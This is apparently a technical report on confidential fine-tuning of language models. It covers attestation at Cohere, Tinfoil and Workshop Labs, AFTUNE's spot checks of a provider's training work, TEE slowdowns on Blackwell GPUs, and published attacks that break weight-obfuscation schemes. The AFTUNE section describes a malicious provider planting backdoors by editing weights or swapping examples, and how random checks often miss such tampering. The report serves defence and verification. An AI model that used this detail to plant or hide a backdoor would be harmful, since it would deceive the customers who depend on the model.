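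Tinfoil's open-source environment is only part of what runs in Silo, Workshop Labs' fine-tuning service. A customer also needs to review the training program that Workshop Labs writes, because that program reads the customer's records.

On September 16, 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, its service for running models on machines reserved for one customer. Kerner reported that day that Cohere planned to release the full serving software so that independent auditors could confirm that it doesn't log or leak data. But Cohere's *Security Model* had already described the software as open source in August, and Cohere's *Remote Attestation* now says that the code is open and reproducibly built.

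Cohere publishes signed lists of approved measurements in a public repository called Integritee and records each release in Rekor, a public transparency log. The lists contain measurements rather than source code, so before relying on them, a customer should make sure that it can download the source, build it and get the listed values.

| Provider | What outsiders can examine | What remains hard to confirm |
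|---|---|---|
| Apple (late 2025) | Source of some components; a research environment; a public log | Whether the source matches the production software |
| WhatsApp (late 2025) | Two outside audit reports | Whether the source matches the production software |
| Tinfoil | Source of its environment; fingerprints of public models | What a customer's private program does |
| Workshop Labs | Log of approved versions, on Tinfoil's open environment | What the training program does, without its source |
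| Cohere | Signed measurements in a public log; source, according to Cohere | What the closed firmware does |

The firmware in the last row comes from the chip maker and the cloud company. Attestation can show its version and that it is genuine, but customers can't read it. The same is true of other services that use these companies' hardware.

Cohere's customers run a small program on their own computers that checks the attestation report before each session and then encrypts their requests. On AMD machines, the program itself examines the evidence from the processor and asks Nvidia to check the GPU. On Intel machines, an Intel service examines the evidence and issues a signed token that lasts a few minutes.

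The difference matters if a bank later has to prove to a regulator what ran. Cohere explains that a third party can verify the Intel token afterwards but not the AMD record, because the customer's own program signs the AMD record with a temporary key. The Model Vault app also displays a green shield, but Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* warns customers not to treat it as proof, because nothing connects the shield to the machine that handled a particular request.

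Software updates are a weak point in any such system. Any change to Cohere's software or settings changes the measurements, and Cohere registers the new values through its build process (Cohere, *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*). The customer's program checks that each list of approved values has a valid signature. This check stops a cloud administrator from substituting other software, but not a bad release from Cohere itself; someone would have to find that in the log.

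Model Vault doesn't yet offer confidential fine-tuning. Cohere's *Supported Models* lists customised Cohere models for inference only, each on a single H100. A bank could use Model Vault to keep its questions to a customised model private, but it would need another way to protect the data used to customise the model.

### Checking that the agreed training took place

A customer who pays for three passes over 100,000 examples might get one pass over 50,000. The resulting model could still pass a quick test. A malicious employee of the provider could also add examples that create a backdoor, then delete those examples once training is over.

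Jin and colleagues designed a system called AFTUNE to catch this kind of cheating when the model is closed and the client never sees its weights. Training runs on ordinary GPUs at close to full speed, and a TEE on the provider's side checks samples of the work afterwards:

1. Before signing any contract, the provider publishes a fingerprint of its base model. The client computes a fingerprint of its own dataset.
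2. The provider divides the job into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers and a few consecutive training steps.
3. During training, the provider saves the values at the edges of each block. These are the activations and gradients that pass between groups of layers, and the weights before and after each group of steps.
4. The provider sends the client fingerprints of these values, so it can't change them later without detection.
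5. After training, the client picks some blocks at random.
6. The TEE loads each chosen block, compares the saved values with their fingerprints and repeats the calculation. It tells the client only whether the results match.

For example, Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and one pass over 2,048 examples in batches of 16 takes 128 steps. If each block covers four layers and eight steps, the job has 8 × 16 = 128 blocks.

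The fingerprints are useful even though the provider computes most of them, because neighbouring blocks share values. The activations leaving one block enter the next, and the weights at the end of one group of steps are the starting weights for the next group. A provider that invents values for one block must also invent matching values for the neighbouring blocks, and so on until it reaches the base model or the dataset, whose fingerprints the client already has.

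The TEE's processor rounds numbers slightly differently from a GPU, so the TEE accepts small discrepancies between their results. Jin and colleagues tested whether a cheating provider could hide a change within this allowance. They found that it couldn't during training, because successful attacks on the weights needed changes orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors. The same method can check the finished model's answers, but with the usual 16-bit numbers the allowance was large enough to hide an attack, so they recommend using at least 32-bit numbers.

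### How many blocks to check

If a provider has tampered with a fraction p of the blocks and the client checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one bad block is about

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If tampering affects 5% of blocks, a client that checks 60 blocks has about a 95% chance of finding it (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only one of 1,000 blocks is affected, 60 checks give the client a 6% chance (60 / 1,000). The client would have to check 950 blocks to be 95% sure of finding that one.

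The number of blocks that cheating affects depends on its purpose, as Jin and colleagues' calculations for the Llama job show:

| What the provider does | Share of blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half the training steps | 5% | 99.3% |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5% | 87.3% |
| Replaces 10% of the examples; client checks any blocks | 20% | 35.9% |
| Replaces 10% of the examples; client checks only blocks that receive data | 10% | 97.8% |
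| Alters 10% of the weights | 50% | 50.0% |

The 97.8% is less impressive than it looks because the client is checking most of the blocks that receive data directly. There are only 16 of these, and a tenth of all the blocks is about 13.

Spot checks therefore work well against a provider that skips work to save money, since it has to skip a lot to save much, but they work badly against one that wants to plant a backdoor. Jin and colleagues tried two known methods of inserting backdoors by editing weights directly, and each affected only two blocks. The tampering was obvious once the TEE recomputed those blocks. But in a job of 1,000 blocks, 60 random checks would include at least one of the two only about 12% of the time, so a client worried about backdoors should check every block.

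The client should also wait until training has finished before it starts checking. Otherwise, the provider can see which blocks the TEE loads during training and may guess where the client is less likely to check.

### What the checks cost

AFTUNE slows training because the GPUs have to compute fingerprints and save the intermediate values. These are the measurements for 2,048 examples:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
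|---|---|---|
| Extra training time, full fine-tuning | 21% | 17% |
| Extra training time, LoRA | 16% | 13% |
| Data saved, full fine-tuning | 146 GB | 206 GB |
| Data saved, LoRA | 115 GB | 151 GB |
| Time to check one block, full fine-tuning | 48 seconds | 78 seconds |
| Time to check one block, LoRA | 34 seconds | 41 seconds |

The full fine-tuning figures were measured with a simple method of updating the weights. With AdamW, a more common method that stores extra values for every weight, the slowdown for Llama rose to 33%.

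Checking is much slower than training. The fully fine-tuned Llama job took 76 seconds, but recomputing all 128 blocks would take about 1.7 hours on one TEE. Several TEEs can share the work, and they don't need GPUs. Storage may be a bigger problem, since at the same rate a single pass over 100,000 examples would produce about 7 terabytes to store.

Silo already fine-tunes models inside a TEE with eight GPUs. Jin and colleagues argue that TEEs are too small to hold the whole training of a large model, but they were using an Intel processor with 16 gigabytes of protected memory, for which this was true. AFTUNE makes most sense for a provider that trains on GPUs without a confidential mode.

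### What AFTUNE leaves exposed

AFTUNE protects the model's weights from the client and lets the client check the provider's work, but the provider still receives the client's records and trains on them in readable form. AFTUNE may also increase the risk to the data, because the provider stores activations and gradients that it would normally discard. An intruder who copied them could try to reconstruct the text, as in the attacks on split fine-tuning. The contract should require the provider to delete these files once the client has finished checking.

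Running the entire job inside a TEE can provide both confidentiality and a record of the training. In June, Tinfoil (2026) proposed this kind of "verifiable clean room" for audits of AI models. A fine-tuning program could produce the record by including fingerprints of the dataset, base model and settings in its signed output. The data owner and the model owner would then depend entirely on the hardware, and researchers have forged attestation reports.

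Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that dependence. They let a provider prove mathematically to a client that it carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the weights. The provider still needs to read the dataset to train the model, so the proof wouldn't keep the records secret from the provider either.

Such proofs also take too long to be practical for now. According to Jin and colleagues, leading systems for proving that a finished model ran correctly take thousands of times as long as running it, and one needed up to 15 extra minutes for a single token from a 13-billion-weight model. Training is harder to prove because it includes the backward pass and the weight updates. It also involves many tokens, since even a dataset of 2,000 letters with 500 tokens each contains a million. VeriLoRA can prove fine-tuning, but the computation required limits it to LoRA.

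A client that lacks the resources for any of this can plant a few examples with a secret trigger in its own training data, then test whether the fine-tuned model responds to the trigger. Jin and colleagues point out that this method, vTune, catches only a provider that skipped the fine-tuning altogether.

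## What does confidential fine-tuning cost in speed and scale?

Fine-tuning inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) is roughly 10% slower on recent hardware, according to the few figures that companies have published. Homomorphic encryption and secret sharing slow it down far more. Scale is often a tighter limit than speed, because the protected machines that Google and Microsoft rent out have a single GPU each, and jobs that need several machines lose their fastest connections.

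### Eight B200s with the protection on and off

The most useful measurement of training comes from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They work at Confidential.ai and used one server with Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each job twice on the same hardware, changing only whether the protection was on. These are the times for one training step:

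| Model | Protection off | Protection on | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 41 billion weights, bf16 | 13.95 seconds | 15.8 seconds | 13% |
| Dense, 41 billion weights, FP8 | 14.5 seconds | 18.0 seconds | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights | 2.16 seconds | 2.40 seconds | 11% |

A dense model uses all its weights for every token, while a mixture of experts uses only some of its sub-networks. The bf16 and FP8 formats store each number in 16 and 8 bits, respectively. At the bf16 rate, a job that normally takes 100 hours would take about 113.

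The delay comes from communication between the GPUs. In the dense model, all eight GPUs share the work of each layer and have to add up their partial results before moving on. In the mixture of experts, different GPUs hold different experts, so each token's data has to be sent to the right GPU. Blackwell encrypts all this traffic. On four B200s, encryption reduced the speed of large direct copies between GPUs by 11 to 18% and made a very small message take about four times as long.

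The arithmetic hardly slows down, because each GPU works on unencrypted data in its own memory. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that a B300, another Blackwell GPU, multiplied matrices at 1,574 trillion operations per second without protection and 1,570 trillion with it. Yin and Wang work at Phala, which also sells confidential computing.

### Why faster arithmetic can raise the percentage

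Encrypting communication slows training by a larger percentage when the arithmetic is faster. Suppose a training step takes 10 seconds of arithmetic and 4 seconds of communication, and encryption adds 1 second to the communication. The step grows from 14 to 15 seconds, or 7%. If a faster number format halves the arithmetic time, the step grows from 9 to 10 seconds, or 11%.

Protection also slows faster GPUs by a larger percentage. Yin and Wang found that, with the same software, it slowed text generation by about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300.

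Asad and Grunseid explain their 24% figure for FP8 this way, but their measurements don't fit the explanation. Without protection, the FP8 step was slightly longer than the bf16 step, not shorter. Protection also added 3.5 seconds to the FP8 step but only 1.85 seconds to the bf16 step, although their explanation depends on both having the same communication. FP8 training can require extra small messages to keep number scales consistent across GPUs, and encryption slows small messages the most. That may account for some of the difference, but they report only total step times for training. Since bf16 was faster with or without protection, it was the better choice for this job.

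### How this compares with Silo

Workshop Labs reports that protection added 11 minutes to a two-hour training run on Silo, its fine-tuning service. That is an increase of 9 or 10%, depending on whether the two hours include the extra minutes.

The two companies' figures are close, but they measured different things:

| | Confidential.ai | Workshop Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Eight B200s | One eight-GPU machine |
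| Training | Megatron, software for training whole models | An adapter on an open-weight model |
| Measurement | Time per step, excluding startup and attestation | Extra time on one run |

Both companies sell confidential computing and benefit from reporting a small slowdown. Asad and Grunseid's paired runs make their result easier to trust, and they also published the unfavorable FP8 figure. The Silo figure is closer to what a fine-tuning customer would experience, but it comes from a single run, so it doesn't show how much the delay varies with the model or dataset.

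Training only an adapter doesn't always reduce the traffic between GPUs. If each layer is split across the GPUs, they have to exchange activations no matter which weights are being trained. If each GPU instead holds a complete copy of the model and works on different examples, the GPUs only need to exchange gradients, and an adapter has far fewer of these than the full model.

### A university study with much larger slowdowns

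In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the University of Southern California studied full training with a complete copy of the model on each GPU. They report that protection made training steps on four GPUs take 8.68 times as long on average. For GPT2-XL, a step took 41.6 times as long.

The GPUs in this setup average their gradients by passing pieces around a ring. For n GPUs, each exchange requires every GPU to encrypt or decrypt data

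4 × (n − 1)

times, which is 12 for four GPUs. The training software split GPT2-XL's gradients into 142 exchanges per step, so each GPU had to do this 12 × 142 = 1,704 times. Sending gradients in many small bundles is normally a good idea, because the GPU can send one bundle while it calculates the next. With encryption, the cost of preparing each bundle outweighs the benefit. When Lee and colleagues increased the bundles from 44 to 430 megabytes, the slowdown for GPT2-XL fell from 41.6 times to about 3 times.

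Dividing the weights between two GPUs instead of copying the whole model to each one made training GPT2-XL only 21% slower.

These figures come from a setup that nobody can rent. Nvidia had not yet released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs, so the researchers wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs. Blackwell instead has dedicated encryption circuits, and Hopper's eight-GPU mode doesn't encrypt this traffic at all. GPT2-XL was also an extreme case, since each GPU had room for only one example at a time, so it did little arithmetic between exchanges. The advice to send fewer, larger bundles probably still applies, but the 41.6 figure is a poor guide to current hardware.

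No university seems to have measured training on Blackwell yet, so customers have to rely on vendors' figures or run their own test.

### Loading the model

Protection slows the link between the CPU and the GPU much more than the links between GPUs. Yin and Wang saw the CPU-GPU link slow from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second on a B300, and Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second on a B200.

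A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each is 140 gigabytes. Loading it at 10 gigabytes per second takes 14 seconds, compared with less than 3 seconds on the unprotected link. The job loads the model only once, so the delay is trivial. In another test, Asad and Grunseid measured just 3.5 gigabytes per second, and they don't explain the difference. Even at that speed, loading would take only 40 seconds.

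Poorly suited software can cause a much longer delay. Yin and Wang loaded a 63-gigabyte model onto a protected B300 in 287 seconds with the default loader and in 8.4 seconds with their own, which opens several encrypted channels in advance and sends weights through them in parallel. At the default loader's speed, a 140-gigabyte model would take more than ten minutes to load, nearly the whole delay that Workshop Labs reported for its two-hour run. But Yin and Wang tested the loaders only with protection on, so encryption may not account for all of the 287 seconds.

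After loading, a text fine-tuning job sends little through this link. A million tokens take up about 4 megabytes at four bytes each. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) warns that training involves large transfers from the CPU, but this applies more to images or to jobs that don't fit in GPU memory. Some training software saves GPU memory by keeping part of the job in the CPU's memory and moving gradients out and weights back at every step. For the 70-billion-weight model, that could mean moving 280 gigabytes per step. Even split across eight GPUs, the transfer would take at least 3.5 seconds at the protected speed.

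### Does Blackwell still use bounce buffers?

Current Blackwell systems still use bounce buffers, the unprotected areas of memory where the CPU and GPU leave encrypted data for each other. The hardware was designed to work without them, and some descriptions of Blackwell claim that it no longer needs them.

Asad and Grunseid checked this by monitoring the decryption software while a B200 sent 8.25 gibibytes to the CPU. They counted 17,505 decryption calls of about 517 kilobytes each, which matched the size of the buffers. Their tests showed that the data bypasses the operating system's general-purpose bounce buffer, but Nvidia's driver uses its own buffers instead. Yin and Wang describe the same arrangement on the B300. The phrase "bounce-buffer CC modes" still appears in the release notes for a later driver, Nvidia's *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)*.

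The confusion probably comes from Nvidia's plans for direct encryption. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support it. Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system. When that support arrives, it should speed up loading, but it won't remove the main slowdown in training, which comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs.

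### Running the tuned model

If the owners want to keep an adapter secret after training, they also have to run it inside a TEE. Measurements of this slowdown vary much more than those for training:

| Measurement | GPU | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, adjusted software | Four or eight B200s | 1.5–3% |
| Nvidia | B300 | 1–7.5% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100 | Under 10% |
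| Yin and Wang, most of their text-generation tests | One B300 | 13–28% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | One B200 | 34–39% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | 35–63% |

Software explains much of the range, though the models and workloads also differ. A model generates text one token at a time, and the CPU may send the GPU nearly 200 separate instructions for each one. Protection adds about 12 millionths of a second to each instruction. In a simplified test by Asad and Grunseid, this made each token take 2.4 times as long. When they bundled the instructions together, each token took only 4% longer.

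The standard software also tries to copy each finished token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one, but under protection the copy holds up the program. In Yin and Wang's tests, one model produced 4,522 tokens per second without protection and 3,550 with it. Turning off this overlap with a single command-line option raised the protected speed to 4,104. A customer who sees a 30% slowdown should therefore check the software before paying for more GPUs.

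### Where customers can rent protected GPUs

Microsoft's Azure was the first cloud to offer the H100 with confidential computing, according to Su in *Now in General Availability*. *Confidential LLM Inference* used a rented Azure machine with one H100 with 94 gigabytes of memory.

Google also offers a protected machine with one H100. According to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*, customers can get it only as a "spot" machine, which Google can take back at short notice, or through "flex-start", where they wait for a machine to become free. Customers cannot reserve these machines or join them into clusters, according to Google Cloud's *Supported configurations*. A long job on a spot machine would need to save encrypted copies of its progress regularly.

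Google's newer option, still in preview, has an RTX Pro 6000 GPU and can be reserved. It uses AMD's SEV, though Nvidia recommends the later SEV-SNP, which also protects memory against tampering.

Customers who need eight protected GPUs have to use specialists such as Tinfoil, which built its service directly on physical servers to run models too large for one GPU. Confidential.ai and Phala have both run protected systems with several GPUs, so Tinfoil's claim in *Private AI Built on Secure Hardware* to be the only platform with multi-GPU confidential computing may no longer be true.

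Yin and Wang found that an eight-GPU B300 server can be divided into protected groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs, whereas Hopper's multi-GPU mode gives all eight to one customer. They ran two protected pairs side by side, and each could see only its own GPUs. A software fault stopped them from testing computation on the full group of eight. They warn that the host's software still controls the switches between GPUs, and that customers can't yet verify that software or its settings through attestation.

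### Why several machines are harder

Large training jobs normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which moves data straight between a GPU and the network. Asad and Grunseid found that turning on protection blocks this feature. Data sent from one GPU to another then has to pass through the CPUs on both machines, crossing the slow encrypted link between GPU and CPU at each end.

At two bytes per weight, full fine-tuning of a model with 41 billion weights produces 82 gigabytes of gradients per step. Moving them through one CPU–GPU link at 10 gigabytes per second takes about 8 seconds, or about 1 second if eight GPUs share the work. The gradients then have to cross the network and another protected link. An adapter with 50 million weights produces only 0.1 gigabytes of gradients, which cross the same CPU–GPU link in a hundredth of a second. Using several protected machines is therefore much more practical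 for adapter training than for full fine-tuning, as long as each machine can hold a complete copy of the base model.

Asad and Grunseid didn't measure training across machines, so a customer should run a short test before booking a long job. Even within one machine, a wrong setting can severely slow communication between GPUs. When Yin and Wang disabled the fast links, the software fell back to a connection of about 10 megabytes per second, slower than many home internet connections.

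### How large a model fits on one machine

Full fine-tuning commonly needs about 16 bytes of GPU memory per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient and twelve for the values the AdamW training method keeps. Adapter training needs two bytes per base weight, plus a small amount for the adapter. The estimates below leave a quarter of the memory free for activations and other temporary data.

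| Protected machine | GPU memory | Full fine-tuning | Adapter training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, one H100 | 80 GB | 4 billion weights | 30 billion |
| Azure, one H100 | 94 GB | 4 billion | 35 billion |
| Eight H200s | 1,128 GB | 53 billion | 420 billion |
| Eight B200s | 1,464 GB | 69 billion | 550 billion |

Storing the base weights at one byte each roughly doubles the adapter limits, sometimes with a small loss of accuracy. Long documents need more memory for activations, which lowers all the limits.

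A hospital that wants to train an adapter for an 8-billion-weight model can use a single protected GPU from Google or Microsoft, which avoids the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs. Full fine-tuning of the same model needs about 128 gigabytes of memory before counting activations. This is too much for one H100 but fits on a single B200, which has 183 gigabytes.

The total bill depends on both the slowdown and any extra hourly charge for protection. If a protected machine costs 20% more per hour and the job takes 13% longer, the bill rises by about 36%, because 1.20 × 1.13 ≈ 1.36.

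## Can most of the model run outside the trusted execution environment?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) may be too small or too slow for a whole language model. Some designs therefore keep a small part of the model inside and run the rest on ordinary GPUs, disguising the numbers to hide their meaning from the host. The tuned model can be as accurate as one tuned in the usual way, but the disguises are much weaker than encryption, and researchers have broken many of them since 2025. For most fine-tuning jobs, a GPU with a confidential mode is now the better choice.

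### Why researchers split the model

Most designs of this kind assume a TEE in the CPU and a fast GPU with no protection. *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025) reports that running a finished model entirely inside the TEE took 112 times as long, compared with 1.49 times for a split design.

Splitting the model is possible because most of its operations are multiplications by the weights. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) puts their share at about 66%, with another 25% for comparing tokens with each other. If the TEE suitably disguises numbers before a multiplication, it can undo the disguise afterwards. This doesn't work for steps such as normalisation, which rescales each token's numbers, but these make up less than 8% of the operations and can stay inside the TEE.

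### How ObfuscaTune disguises the numbers

ObfuscaTune, designed by Frikha and colleagues at Huawei, applies this idea to fine-tuning a secret model on private data in a third party's cloud. The model owner sends its weights to the TEE, which disguises the large layers and passes them to an ordinary GPU.

Let each column of X be the list of numbers that represents one token, so that each row of Xᵀ is a token, and let W be a weight matrix. The TEE picks a random matrix R that has an inverse. It sends out XᵀR and R⁻¹W, and the GPU multiplies them:

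(XᵀR)(R⁻¹W) = Xᵀ(RR⁻¹)W = XᵀW

R and its inverse cancel, so the GPU gets the right answer without receiving X or W. For example, let R be a rotation by about 53 degrees, with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6):

| | Real | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Token | (5, 10) | (11, 2) |
| First row of weights | (1, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Second row of weights | (3, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Result | (35, 20) | (35, 20) |

The first number in the result is 35 with both the real numbers (5 × 1 + 10 × 3) and the disguised ones (11 × 3 + 2 × 1).

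A model repeats the same kind of block many times. One block works like this:

1. The TEE normalises the numbers for each token, multiplies them by a random matrix R_a and sends them to the ordinary GPU.
2. The GPU multiplies them by the disguised weights. This gives the true queries, keys and values, three lists of numbers per token that determine how much each token draws on the others.
3. The GPU combines the tokens accordingly and multiplies the result by the block's output weights, which the TEE has disguised with another random matrix, R_b.
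4. The TEE receives the output, removes R_b and carries out the next normalisation.
5. The second half of the block, a pair of large layers called the MLP, goes through the same process with new random matrices.

At the start of the job, the TEE decrypts the data owner's records and looks up the numbers for each token. After the last block, it computes the prediction and the error. GPT2-XL has 48 blocks, so the numbers leave the TEE and come back at least 96 times before the model makes a prediction.

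### Why the random matrices have to be rotations

Computers round numbers, and a badly chosen disguise magnifies the errors. Suppose a computer keeps three digits, and the disguise turns a = 1.23 and b = 4.56 into

100a + b = 127.56 and 100a − b = 118.44

The computer stores 128 and 118. Undoing the disguise gives b = (128 − 118) / 2 = 5, about 10% too high. The disguise stretched b only a hundredth as much as a, so rounding removed most of the detail in b.

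The condition number measures this risk. It is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a list of numbers divided by the smallest, which is 100 in this example. Frikha and colleagues use only orthogonal matrices, which are rotations, sometimes combined with a reflection. These don't stretch or shrink a list of numbers, so their condition number is 1, the lowest possible. The inverse of an orthogonal matrix is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so computing it adds no error.

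The smallest GPT-2 model's accuracy on WebQuestions was 16.8% with a condition number of 1, 15.5% at 8 and 14.7% at 128, but only 0.3% at 160.

### Accuracy and speed

Frikha and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for four GPT-2 models, with between 117 million and 1.5 billion weights, on four sets of questions. These are the accuracies for the largest, GPT2-XL:

| Questions | Unprotected | ObfuscaTune | Arbitrary random matrices |
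|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions | 32.4% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 34.2% | 33.2% | 14.8% |
| PIQA | 74.1% | 73.9% | 52.5% |
| SciQ | 93.5% | 93.6% | 20.5% |

An accuracy of 52.5% on PIQA is barely better than guessing, because each question has two possible answers. With orthogonal matrices, the largest loss in accuracy was 2.8 percentage points, for GPT2-Large on OpenBookQA. ObfuscaTune therefore avoids the large loss that offsite-tuning had on WebQuestions.

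About 5.2% of GPT2-XL's weights stayed inside the TEE. Nearly all of these are in the token embedding table, which has about 80 million entries (50,257 × 1,600). Frikha and colleagues estimate that the share would fall below 0.5% for the version of Llama 3 with 405 billion weights.

Training took 1.5 times as long as usual for the smallest model and 4.3 times as long for GPT2-XL. The experiment used a second ordinary GPU in place of the TEE, so it shows that the mathematics works but doesn't measure any slowdown from a real TEE's protections.

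### What the host can still see

Frikha and colleagues ran no attacks on ObfuscaTune. They rely on the login to stop the host from pairing texts with their disguised numbers, but a host may already know some of the text. If every letter from a hospital starts with the same address, the host can pair those words with the numbers it sees.

There is also a leak that their paper doesn't discuss, which follows from the choice of orthogonal matrices. The host has XᵀR and can multiply it by its own transpose:

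(XᵀR)(XᵀR)ᵀ = XᵀRRᵀX = XᵀX

R cancels out because RRᵀ is the identity matrix for any orthogonal R. The entry in row i and column j of XᵀX is the dot product of the vectors for tokens i and j, a standard measure of similarity. The host can therefore measure how similar any two tokens in the text are at that point in the model.

In the small example, suppose the rotation turns a second token, (5, 5), into (7, −1). The dot product of the real tokens is 5 × 5 + 10 × 5 = 75, and the dot product of the disguised tokens is 11 × 7 + 2 × (−1) = 75. A different rotation might turn the tokens into (10, 5) and (7, 1), but their dot product would still be 10 × 7 + 5 × 1 = 75.

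Frikha and colleagues recommend changing the random matrices regularly, for example every hour, so that the host can't match common tokens with common words. Disguising GPT2-XL again takes less than ten seconds. But changing the matrices doesn't hide the similarities, and it doesn't affect the queries, keys and values, because R has already cancelled out of them. In the first block of GPT-2, these depend only on a token and its position, so the same token in the same position gives the same query whatever R is, apart from gradual changes as training updates the weights. A host could still count how often each query appears.

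Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy from Symmetry*, acknowledge similar leaks in their own design, which rotates the vectors representing text before sending them to a server. The server can still see the vectors' lengths, the distances between them, repeated tokens and the scores that determine how tokens draw on each other. When the table of token vectors was public and had not been fine-tuned, matching lengths alone could identify nearly every token. That attack wouldn't transfer directly to ObfuscaTune, which keeps the table secret and normalises the vectors before they leave the TEE. Although the similarities aren't readable text, they are useful clues for an attacker who also knows something about the model.

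A non-orthogonal R would hide XᵀX, but the queries, keys and values would still be readable. If R had a condition number of 8, accuracy in the WebQuestions test would drop by about 1.3 percentage points.

### Does having too many unknowns protect the secrets?

Frikha and colleagues' main security argument is that a host trying to recover X and the four attention weight matrices has five unknowns but only four equations. For any invertible matrix M, replacing X with (M⁻¹)ᵀX and each of the query, key and value matrices W with MW gives the same queries, keys and values. The equations therefore have infinitely many solutions and don't identify the real one.

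This correctly shows that the host can't calculate the original weights from these equations alone, but a thief only needs weights that work. The disguised weights the host already has are one of the infinitely many solutions, and they produce exactly the right queries, keys and values. To get a working model, the host would have to undo or replace the parts hidden in the TEE, which are about 5% of the weights plus the random matrices. The argument doesn't cover whether the host could train good replacements, which is an open question.

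The argument also assumes that the host knows nothing else about the secrets. If the base model is open-weight, the host knows W and sees R⁻¹W, so it can solve for R and read all the data. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (Belikov and Fedotov, 2026) points out this flaw in STIP, an earlier design that shuffles numbers instead of rotating them.

Even a secret model can be vulnerable if its owner made it by lightly fine-tuning a public one. The host can search for the rotation that best lines up the public weights with the disguised ones. Yukhimchuk and colleagues rotated their weights on both sides, which makes this search harder, and their attacks gave nearly random results after further fine-tuning. ObfuscaTune rotates the query, key and value weights on only one side, so the host can calculate the best fit directly with a standard formula.

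Readable keys and values are dangerous for the same reason. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker who has them and the model's weights can reconstruct the text. The attacker tries likely tokens in its own copy of the model until one gives a matching key or value, then moves on to the next token. ObfuscaTune's host isn't supposed to have the weights, but the model owner does, so the two could read the hospital's letters if they worked together.

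The adapter is also exposed, because Frikha and colleagues placed it outside the TEE during training. The host could therefore read what the model had learnt from the private records, as well as most of the model the adapter attaches to. Their equations cover only the forward pass, so they don't show what the gradients reveal.

### Attacks on disguised weights

Researchers have tested other disguises more thoroughly, mainly in designs for running finished models on customers' devices. The owner fine-tunes a public model, keeps a small part in the device's TEE and disguises the rest to stop the customer, who controls the GPU, from copying the model.

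Most of these disguises treat each column of a weight matrix separately, moving it to a different position or multiplying it by a secret number. Neither operation changes the column's direction. For example, scaling might turn the column (3, 4) into (6, 8), which points the same way. Fine-tuning usually changes directions only slightly, so the same column in the public model might be (3.1, 3.9).

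Wang and colleagues used this in an attack called ArrowMatch. It matches each disguised column to the public column with the most similar direction, then adjusts the lengths by training on less than 1% of the original amount of data. It matched columns with over 98% accuracy and broke all five disguises they tested. The copies it produced performed 1.67 times as well as copies made only by querying the model, compared with 1.70 times when the weights weren't disguised.

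Wang and colleagues' own defence, ArrowCloak, scales each column and changes its direction by adding a different multiple of the same secret list of numbers, called the mask. It then shuffles the columns. They argued that undoing this was as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography.

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke ArrowCloak too, in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (August 2026). In a simplified case, a mask of (0, 0, 1) changes only the third number in each column, so an attacker can match the columns by the other two. A real mask points in an arbitrary direction, but an attacker can find it because every column contains some of it, which makes it the strongest pattern in the matrix.

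The attack removes that direction from both the disguised and the public weights before matching them. It recovered 99.92–100% of the matches without querying the model or using any training data. Its copies of three text and image classifiers gave the same answers as the originals 94.4–99.5% of the time. Liu and colleagues also found that the argument for ArrowCloak's security was backwards. Wang and colleagues had rewritten their own problem to look like Learning with Errors, but they needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors.

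Using more masks helped only partly. In a test on BERT, a small language model, increasing the number of mask directions from 64 to 512 reduced the rebuilt model's agreement with the original from 95.5% to 48%. However, the attack still found 99.98% of the column matches with 512 directions. Extra masks also give the TEE more work.

### Why fast disguises tend to leak

Using the outside GPU only helps if the TEE can remove the disguise with much less work than the original multiplication. Suppose the TEE hides W by adding a matrix N of completely random numbers. The GPU returns XᵀW + XᵀN, and the TEE has to subtract XᵀN. Calculating XᵀN takes as much work as calculating XᵀW inside the TEE.

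Designers therefore use matrices with a simpler structure, which attackers can exploit. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that the weight disguises in seven published designs, including ArrowCloak and LoRO, all fit one formula:

(W + S + L)DΠ

S changes a few individual weights, L adds a small number of shared mask directions, D rescales the columns, and Π shuffles them. The Collapse attack works against all four combined, so adding more of these disguises doesn't solve the problem.

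Several designs change the disguise regularly, but this can help the attacker. The real weights stay the same while most of the disguise changes, so an attacker can tell them apart by comparing versions. The Collapse attack needs four versions, then uses a small amount of training data to correct the remaining errors. Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that mixes columns and rows, but they tested it only against the original Collapse and don't claim that it would withstand an attack designed for it.

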